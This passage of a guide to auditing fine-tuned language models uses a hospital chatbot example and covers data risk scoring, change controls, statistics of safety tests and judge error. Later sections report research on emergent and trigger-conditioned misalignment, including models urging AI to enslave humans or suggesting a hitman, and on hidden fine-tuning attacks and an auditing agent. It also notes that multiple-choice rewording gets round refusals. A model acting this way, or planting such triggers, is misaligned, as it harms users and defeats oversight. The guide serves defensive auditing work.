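where uₘ(z) is the scaled change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also of length one. Each pair of angle brackets gives a number from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If a change scores 0.04 for danger and −0.01 for safety, that matrix adds 0.05 to the risk.

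To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked 5,000 examples, split them into five groups of 1,000 from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. It also includes results for a simpler method, in which an existing safety-scoring model rates each example directly.

| Model and data | Ranking method | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
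|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Risk score | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Safety-scoring model | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Risk score | 66% | 27% | 25% | 10% | <1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Safety-scoring model | 70% | 7% | 34% | 15% | 16% |

Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the harmful share fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases. The simpler method did so in one of six. But it separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well, with an average gap of 44 points against 50 for the new score, so it is a reasonable first check for an auditor without the weights. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the groups for a version four times its size, which reduces the computation needed to examine large models.

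A low score does not show that an example is safe. When Wang and colleagues used scores from Qwen to sort data for Llama, the model trained on the "safest" group still answered 28% of harmful requests. The results also depend on the starting weights used in the calculation. When these were poorly chosen, the share of harmful requests answered after training on the riskiest Qwen group fell from 71% to 38%, which means the ranking had missed many of the worst examples. Both datasets contain general instructions, and the tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so the score may not identify examples that teach a chatbot to invent drug doses.

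The hospital's auditor could use the score to decide which of the 6,000 answers to read first, then retrain the model without the highest-scoring ones and see whether refusals recover. Clinicians should decide what to remove permanently, since patients may need some of those answers.

### The developer's own checks

A good record can go out of date the day after the audit, so the auditor also examines how the developer controls changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines cover companies that distribute fine-tuned models as well as those that build models from scratch. The controls below are the most relevant to fine-tuning, each with an example from the hospital case.

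| Control | What the auditor checks | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A&A-03, audit planning | Written rules name the changes that trigger a new audit, including retraining and a shift in use | A new audit before the chatbot serves the maternity ward |
| CCC-02, release testing | Each sampled release has test results, documented limits, a way to undo it and the required approvals | Clinical and security leads both sign the release |
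| CCC-04, unauthorised changes | Only named people can alter weights, data or safety settings, and attempts by others fail | The engineer who trains the adapter cannot approve it |
| CCC-06, baselines | The developer has recorded the approved data, settings, weights, tests and pass marks, and can trace each change | The change log links each adapter to its data file |
| CCC-07, detecting deviations | Alarms go off when the auditor deliberately introduces a fault | The auditor puts an old adapter on a test server |
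| MDS-05, documentation | The published description matches the current model | The leaflet for patients describes the current version |
| MDS-10, monitoring | The developer tracks performance against set limits and investigates sudden shifts | Staff review a weekly count of unsafe answers |

The guidelines also require the developer to retest a model after fixing a fault, but they set no limit on the share of harmful answers. A supplier that allows 10% could satisfy CCC-06 as fully as one that allows 1%, provided it documented and applied its limit. Compliance gives the auditor a reason to trust the supplier's record, but evidence that the chatbot is safe still has to come from tests.

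The developer also decides which changes are "significant" enough for a new audit. The late collapse in safety that Wang and colleagues reported is a reason not to exempt updates just because they look small. A workable rule for the hospital would be to rerun a fixed set of safety tests whenever the hash of the weights or tokenizer changes, or when anyone edits the system prompt or filters. A new base model, a new source of training data or a new group of patients would require a full audit.

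Monitoring after release can use part of the same test set. If the hospital sends the live chatbot 100 questions about lethal doses each week and refusals suddenly fall while the model's hash stays the same, the likely cause is a change to the system prompt, the filters or the software that runs the model.

### Automatic screening by fine-tuning services

Some services check every fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, including hate, violence, illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The documentation does not give the thresholds or the test questions, and none of the categories covers medical accuracy. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

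According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure screens fine-tuning jobs at two points. It scans the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model for harmful responses before allowing deployment. The data scan can also reject legitimate work. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the scan had flagged 70 violent examples that an organisation needed to train a classifier. Deleting such examples would let the job pass but might leave the classifier unable to recognise violence.

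Safety check results can change even when the customer changes nothing. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had passed the safety checks now failed with the same settings and random seed. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. An auditor who accepts a pass from such a service should therefore record its date and the categories tested, and treat it as a minimum check by the company that sold the training.

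### The hospital's completed record

The supplier's record might look like this after the auditor has checked it. The details are illustrative.

| Item | Supplier's entry | Auditor's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Open instruction-following model, 8 billion weights, hash 9f2c… | Recomputed the hash and compared it with the developer's published one | Match |
| Adapter | LoRA, rank 16, hash 41be… | Recomputed the hash and verified the supplier's signature | Match |
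| Training data | 6,000 answers by 14 nurses; 212 others removed because they identified patients | Traced a sample of 300 to their authors; read the 300 with the highest risk scores | Four answers have no known author |
| Training settings | Three passes, batches of eight, learning rate and seed listed | Retrained three times | Hashes differ; answers similar |
| Choice of checkpoint | Second of three, because nurses preferred its answers | Read the nurses' ratings | Confirmed, but nobody had compared refusals |
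| System prompt and filters | Version 4 of the prompt; a filter for self-harm | Compared with the live settings | Match |
| Known failures | Two wrong answers about missed blood thinners | Read the complaints log | Found a third |
| Model on the hospital's server | Base model plus adapter 41be… | Recomputed the hash of the file in use | No match: one merged, compressed file that is absent from the record |

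The auditor can continue despite most of these problems. For the four answers without an author, the auditor should search the data more widely and add a note to the report. The auditor can also turn the third complaint into another test question. The problem in the last row should stop the audit. Somebody merged the adapter into the base model and compressed the result, perhaps only to save memory, but nobody recorded how, and the file could contain a different adapter altogether. Tests of the recorded model would therefore not be tests of the chatbot that patients are using.

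The supplier has two ways to restart the audit. It can repeat the merge and compression from the recorded files, using documented software, and show that the resulting file has the same hash as the one on the server. Or it can replace the file on the server with a newly built one and add that file's hash to the record. The auditor then tests that exact file, because compression can itself change a model's answers.

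## Measuring what fine-tuning changed in the model's outputs

Once the file on the hospital's server matches the record, the auditor can start testing it. The basic method is to give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts under the same settings, and compare their answers prompt by prompt:

1. Load both models from the recorded files, with the same software, system prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer). The temperature should be the one patients will get.
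2. Try a few prompts and read the answers. Leave these prompts out of the final count, because the auditor may adjust the set-up after seeing them.
3. Run the full set on both models and save every prompt, answer and setting. If the hospital relies on a filter, run the set with the filter on and again with it off.
4. Shuffle the answers so that nobody scoring them can tell which model wrote which, and score them all in the same way.
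5. Calculate the difference between the models and how much of it could be due to chance.

The trial in step 2 catches faults in the set-up. Compression, software bugs or a wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) can degrade a model in ways that don't show up in average scores, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The Network recommends comparing early results with published ones. If the base model does far worse than its developer reported, the auditor should first suspect a fault in the set-up.

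The same guide says that scoring should always be identical across models, but the prompts may vary with the purpose of the test. The auditor uses the same prompts for every model to find out what the training changed. To find out whether the training was worth doing, the auditor can also give the base model a prompt designed to get its best answers, such as an instruction to answer as a ward nurse would.

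A full comparison needs five measurements:

| Measurement | Test for the hospital chatbot | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task skill | Nurses rate answers to new patient questions | Approving a harmless model that cannot do the job |
| Coherence | Auditor reads a sample of answers and computes a fluency score for all of them | Counting gibberish as harmful, or as safe |
| Harmful answers | General harmful prompts, plus questions about lethal doses | Missing a loss of refusals |
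| Refusals of harmless requests | Innocent questions that sound dangerous | Passing a model that refuses everything |
| Risks specific to the use | Questions about drugs absent from the training data | Trusting a general test to cover a hospital |

### Task skill and coherence

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues measured skill, coherence and safety together. They took four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained LoRA adapters for each one on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of adapter settings. They saved a checkpoint after each of five training passes, and every checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a judge model, marked each answer as safe or harmful.

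Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and Science10k contains science questions with worked reasoning. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter, and BoolQ asks for a true or false answer about a passage. These are some of the results for the most accurate checkpoint of each model:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
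|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | GSM8k | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Science10k | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | ARC | 19.3% | 68.6% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | GSM8k | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | ARC | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | ARC | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

The fivefold increase in the last row overstates how much less safe the model became after fine-tuning on school science questions. When the researchers read the answers, they found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ often answered the safety prompts in the same short format. When one prompt asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, a fine-tuned Llama model replied "FALSE" because it had lost the ability to hold a conversation. Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe, although it would not help anyone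 commit a crime.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model; they used GPT-2, an old and small one. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. Among the checkpoints of the 4-billion Qwen model, the share of answers marked harmful rose with perplexity. A high score should prompt the auditor to read the answers before trusting the judge. A low score is no evidence of accuracy, because a fluent sentence with the wrong dose in it also scores low.

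If the product is only meant to give one-word answers, the auditor can instead rewrite the harmful prompts in that format. This may reveal more than the original prompts. The paper cites evidence that people can get round a model's refusals by turning a harmful request into a multiple-choice question.

A higher benchmark score can overstate the gain in task skill. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.3% on ARC before fine-tuning, although most ARC questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%. Some of its errors were probably answers in a format the scoring program could not recognise. If so, part of the rise to 68.6% after fine-tuning came from learning the answer format, not from learning more science. At the hospital, the auditor should count correct answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.

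The auditor has to test the fine-tuned model even if the supplier says it used a training method designed to preserve safety. The researchers tested one such method, SafeLoRA, which adjusts an adapter after training to bring it closer to the base model's safety training. It usually lowered the share of harmful answers from the Llama models, but also made them less accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Science10k, even the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (6.6% compared with 5.7%) and was less accurate (67.8% compared with 77.7%).

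### Harmful answers and unnecessary refusals

A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, for example by explaining the danger or pointing to a helpline. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, from SORRY-Bench, to mark whether each answer complied with the request. For models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For the smallest model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose. The auditor has to choose the measure that fits the claim. The hospital claims that the chatbot does not give out lethal doses, so a kind reply with a crisis number should pass even though it is not a refusal.

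Answers that comply with a harmful request also vary in severity. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One offered a feeble remark about the economy, and the other produced a list of abuse. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance, but a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic scored them 0.04 and 0.90. In the hospital, advice to take a vitamin twice and advice to take a blood thinner twice are both wrong, but the second is more dangerous, and a score that counts them equally will mislead clinicians deciding what to do.

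The auditor also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to catch a model that passes by refusing everything. XSTest, a public test, has 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe ones, so their results do not show whether the models that became safer also refused more harmless requests. A hospital version could include "How do I kill the germs in my wound dressing?" and "What is the most paracetamol I can safely take in a day?"

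Safety also varies with the stage of training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally worsened during the first and second passes through the training data, then improved. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started. A year earlier, Fraser and colleagues had found that harmfulness rose or stayed at its raised level as training continued, while Wang and colleagues found that most of the damage came late. The three studies used different models, data and settings, and nobody has yet explained the recovery. The auditor should therefore run the safety prompts on all three of the hospital supplier's checkpoints, as well as the released file.

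Auditors should report results separately for each set of prompts, because the choice of prompts can reverse a verdict, as it did for the Llama model trained on school mathematics. Fine-tuning can also make image generators less safe. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) scores them on safety, obedience to the prompt, image quality and how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning. It reports that models that had been safe often produced explicit or violent pictures after training on innocent ones.

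### Checking the judge model

A judge model marks some safe answers as harmful and misses some harmful ones. To measure both error rates, the auditor draws a random sample of answers from each model and has at least two people label them without seeing the judge's marks or knowing which model wrote each answer. Alam and colleagues did this with 250 images and three annotators, taking the majority view as correct. On average across five categories, their automated judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of harmful ones. It did worst on violence, where it missed 17% of harmful images.

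Errors of that size make an absolute limit meaningless when harm is rare. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are truly harmful and the judge has those average error rates, the judge will report

0.02 × 0.89 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.6%

Nearly all of the flagged answers would be false alarms. A comparison between two models is less affected if the judge makes the same errors on both, because the false alarms largely cancel and the measured difference is 79% of the true one. But fine-tuning changes a model's style, which can cause the judge to make different errors, as the one-word answers showed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the base model's safe answers and 4% of the fine-tuned model's, the measured rate of unsafe answers will rise by almost three points even if the true rate is unchanged. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

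The percentage of labels on which judge and humans agree is a poor summary. If 93% of answers are safe, a judge that marks everything as safe agrees with the humans 93% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The SORRY-Bench judge scored 0.81 against human labels in its makers' tests, a good result. But those tests used ordinary answers, so the score doesn't show whether the judge is reliable on a newly fine-tuned model with an unusual style.

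Auditors can also use the human labels to correct the judge's total through prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network suggests. Suppose the judge marks 7% of all answers as harmful. In a random sample of 200 answers, it marks 14 and clinicians mark 10. The judge is 2 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 5%. The auditor must widen the interval around that estimate because a correction based on 200 labels is imprecise.

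Test prompts can also contain errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues built one of their four collections by having GPT-4o sort prompts by whether the user's intent was harmful, then keeping 500 that it classed as clearly harmful. They checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 78.

### How much scores vary by chance

Fraser and colleagues tested how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the examples. Each checkpoint's score was the share of the 440 harmful SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled.

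Fine-tuning raised the score in every combination, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 40 answers on 440 prompts despite otherwise identical training. Some of the gap comes from the training and some from randomness in the answers, because the researchers generated them at a temperature of 0.7.

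Testing the same model five times also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for their bases. One fine-tuned model, asked to insult Asian students, refused and told the user to be ashamed, but wrote a racist paragraph when given the same prompt again. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models but made no clear difference to Mistral. The researchers recommend testing at every setting users can choose.

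They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, which suggests that new content or style causes most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of training. For one of the hospital's control fine-tunes, the auditor could train the base model on its own answers to the 6,000 patient questions.

The harmfulness of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell after fine-tuning. The researchers think that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. If so, an audit of a hosted model measures the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the provider's safeguards. Partway through the study, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, and they had to drop ten prompts. An auditor should get the provider's permission before sending hundreds of harmful requests. If some prompts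 still have to be dropped, the auditor should exclude them from both models' results.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for repeats. The International Network notes that answers still vary, for example because the provider processes requests in batches. How much repeats help depends on where the variation lies. With n prompts and k answers to each, the uncertainty of the average score is

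standard error = √( (B + W/k) / n )

B is the variance between prompts, or how much the chance of a harmful answer differs from one prompt to the next. W is the variance within prompts, or how much answers to the same prompt differ. If a model always fails on the same 7% of prompts and never on the others, W is zero and repeating a prompt adds no information. If it has a 7% chance of failing on every prompt, B is zero and five answers per prompt give as much information as one answer each to five times as many prompts.

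These two models would also need different remedies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a developer can target a fixed set of failures, but that failures that change from run to run make a system hard to deploy at all. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives some support for that number, because its statistical model, using five trials per task, closely tracked results based on 80.

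Repeating a question matters most when the harm is rare and serious. If the model has a 2% chance of recommending a lethal dose when asked a particular question, a single test will probably miss it. If 50 patients ask that question, the chance that at least one of them gets that answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The auditor should collect dozens of answers to each of the hospital's most dangerous questions and report the worst as well as the average.

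### A worked example

Suppose the auditor puts 1,840 general safety prompts to the hospital's base model and to the chatbot, takes one answer per prompt, and scores them with a judge that has passed its check. The base gives 74 harmful answers and the chatbot gives 129. Matching the answers prompt by prompt gives this table:

| | Chatbot safe | Chatbot harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base safe** | 1,676 | 90 | 1,766 |
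| **Base harmful** | 35 | 39 | 74 |
| **Total** | 1,711 | 129 | 1,840 |

Only the prompts on which the verdict changed affect the difference. There are 90 newly harmful answers and 35 newly safe ones:

difference = (90 − 35) / 1,840 = 3.0 percentage points

standard error = √( 90 + 35 − (90 − 35)²/1,840 ) / 1,840 = 0.60 points

95% interval = 3.0 ± 1.96 × 0.60 = about 1.8 to 4.2 points

If the auditor treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval would be wider, from 1.5 to 4.5. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts are hard for both models, and comparing the models on the same prompt removes that shared difficulty. The whole interval lies above a one-point margin, so on these prompts the chatbot is worse than its base by more than that margin would allow.

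The table also shows which answers most need human review. Clinicians can read all 125 pairs of answers on which the verdict changed, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They should also read a sample of the 1,676 pairs in which the judge passed both answers, because any newly harmful answer that the judge missed would be among them. If they read 300 of these pairs and find no harmful answers, as many as 1% of the 1,676 pairs, or about 17, could still contain one.

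After fine-tuning, the responses to 35 prompts went from harmful to safe. Training may not explain all 35 changes, because some verdicts would have changed if the base model had answered the same prompts twice. Running the base model a second time shows how many verdicts change without training.

### What the interval covers

The interval from 1.8 to 4.2 points is for the one checkpoint file the hospital will use, tested on prompts like these with this system prompt, temperature and judge. It accounts for how the result might vary with a different set of similar prompts, and for the randomness in a single answer to each.

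The condition "prompts like these" is important because a test score can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions that the test represents. The usual formula for uncertainty divides the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak. The hospital needs the wider interval, for generalized accuracy, because it cares about questions that patients have not asked yet.

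The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Asking for a lethal dose in 300 wordings gives less information than asking 300 different questions. If 300 prompts consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the test is as informative as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent questions. In that case, the auditor should average the results for each question before calculating the interval.

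These results cover only the file the auditor tested, not a second training run. Fraser and colleagues got scores nine points apart from two seeds, which is three times the difference in the worked example. If the supplier claims that its training recipe raises harmful answers by about three points, or that monthly retraining is safe without a new test, the auditor has to train several models from the recipe and compare them.

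Suppose five runs with different seeds give rises of 3.0, 0.9, 4.8, 1.7 and 2.6 points. The average is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 1.47. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96:

2.6 ± 2.78 × 1.47 / √5 = about 0.8 to 4.4 points

This interval is wider than the earlier one, even though it uses five times as many answers, because the number of training runs now limits the precision. It also treats the 1,840 prompts as fixed. NIST describes generalized linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together. An auditor could use one to account for both prompts and training runs, but would have to make more assumptions about the data.

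Several fine-tuning runs need not cost much. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini once on their Alpaca data and $37.95 to do so on Dolly. But a hospital deciding whether to use a single released checkpoint does not need several runs, because the relevant interval is the one for that checkpoint.

### Current guidance on benchmark tests

NIST has published two relevant documents. The first, AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton's comment, the draft names the randomness of answers and the choice of test questions as sources of variation. It also warns that the statistics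 may leave out other sources, such as prompt format, and advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as averages.

AI 800-3, published in February 2026, explains the statistics behind the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. NIST tried the methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. Their answers to each question were fairly consistent across attempts on one set but varied more on the other. An auditor who looked only at the average would miss this difference, which affects whether to spend the budget on more prompts or more repeats of each prompt.

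The International Network built on AI 800-2 in July 2026 with advice for outside evaluators. It asks them to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to work out in advance how many test questions they need. For a paired comparison, an approximate formula is

n ≈ 7.84 × q / δ²

where q is the share of prompts whose verdict changes, δ is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% level. In the worked example, q was 6.8%. Detecting a three-point rise would take about 600 prompts and a one-point rise about 5,300, so the auditor's 1,840 prompts are too few to enforce a one-point margin reliably.

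This guidance concentrates on what models can do. The Network's document leaves out tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the tests an auditor most needs after fine-tuning. The auditor can still use the statistical methods, but has to find or write suitable prompts. NIST began to address that gap in August 2026 with a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives instead of relying on generic ones.

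## Searching for behaviour nobody declared

The comparison on 1,840 prompts finds only the faults that those prompts bring out. It could miss a behaviour planted behind a trigger, such as the three words Qi and colleagues used. Training on a narrow task can also accidentally change how the model handles subjects the auditor had no reason to test, and the comparison could miss that too.

Adding more prompts does little to find a planted trigger, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. A broad unintended change is easier to find because many prompts reveal it, but the auditor has to ask about subjects unrelated to the training data.

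### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example of such a change became public in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

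The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or the interests of its users, and here the misalignment spread far beyond the training data. The researchers measured it by asking each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampling answers at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. For GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers selected the eight questions, so these rates do not show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

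Betley and colleagues ran three control experiments to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same broad change. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content.

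The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so an auditor who tested only refusals could pass a model that gives dangerous answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues also describe another group's work, in which training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. If some of the hospital's 6,000 answers are wrong, training on them could cause misaligned answers on other subjects as well as factual errors about tablets. The auditor should therefore include open questions about money, relationships and politics, even though the chatbot's job is to answer patients.

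Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of activations that the model had before fine-tuning. Removing that pattern throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it more brittle than earlier work suggested. It also found that a few good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once mostly because the training answers differed in length. The auditor's control fine-tunes should therefore use answers about as long as the nurses' answers.

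### Why the standard eight questions are not enough

Models differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and invented facts, with 3,202 test items. For each dataset they left out the items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour, the change is

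Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A rise from 40% to 70% gives a Δ of 0.5, because it covers half of the distance from 40% to 100%. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's near-zero result may reflect its unusual design, because the adapters left parts of most layers untouched. The researchers trained each combination only once.

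They also put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change, but missed some changes completely. The eight models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Those trained on misaligned answers to mathematics problems also averaged 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31. The questions are a useful quick check, but a score of zero does not rule out harmful changes in a model.

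The choice of test questions matters because fine-tuning can make a model's answers to some questions more misaligned than its answers to others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This might eventually help auditors choose questions likely to reveal a problem.

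### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Developers often mix harmless data into a training set to dilute bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that this can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to answer as a Python string. The prompt resembled the coding examples but requested nothing harmful.

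| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

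After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time with the coding-style prompt. Training on insecure code requested for teaching, which Betley and colleagues had found harmless, also had a hidden effect. When the question mentioned preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

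An auditor with the training data can use it to write better tests. At the hospital, the auditor would copy the layout, greeting and tone of the 6,000 examples and ask about other subjects in that style. The auditor should also write a separate set of prompts, each sharing a feature with one of the four answers that have no known author.

### An AI agent that audits fine-tuned models

Reading thousands of examples and devising tests for each suspicion takes people a long time. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the task to an AI agent, a model that can choose and use software tools over many steps. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, can see the training data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model, but it cannot see their weights. It chooses its own order of work. A typical audit goes like this:

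1. The agent reads individual training examples. It can also have another model summarise the whole dataset in pieces, so that a few bad examples among thousands do not escape notice.
2. It forms a suspicion about what the data might teach, such as obedience to a certain kind of instruction.
3. It sends the same prompts to both models and compares the answers. If the data contain coded text, it can write Python programs to encode its questions and decode the answers.
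4. It runs the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues compiled, either unchanged or adapted to its suspicion. It might add a system prompt from the training data, for example.
5. It gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (highly dangerous), with the evidence for it.

Whoever runs the agent then sets a threshold. With every tool available, Egler and colleagues flagged a model if it scored 9 or 10.

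They tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tunes, all made through OpenAI's service. Some attacks made a model obey harmful requests only under particular instructions, after a trigger, or in coded text. Others used emergent misalignment, hid a few bad examples in ordinary data, or passed on a misaligned model's traits through numbers that looked meaningless. The harmful examples looked innocent on their own, so ordinary content filters missed them. The harmless fine-tunes included ones on Alpaca, data about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching.

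The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which made more than 1,400 audits altogether. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that ended in a flag when the threshold allowed no false positives, 1% or 5%:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
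| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

When the agent could only ask questions, it found almost nothing, because without the training data it had little idea what to ask. An auditor of a hosted model who cannot see the customer's data should expect similar difficulty. The agent achieved its best detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, with the full set of tools.

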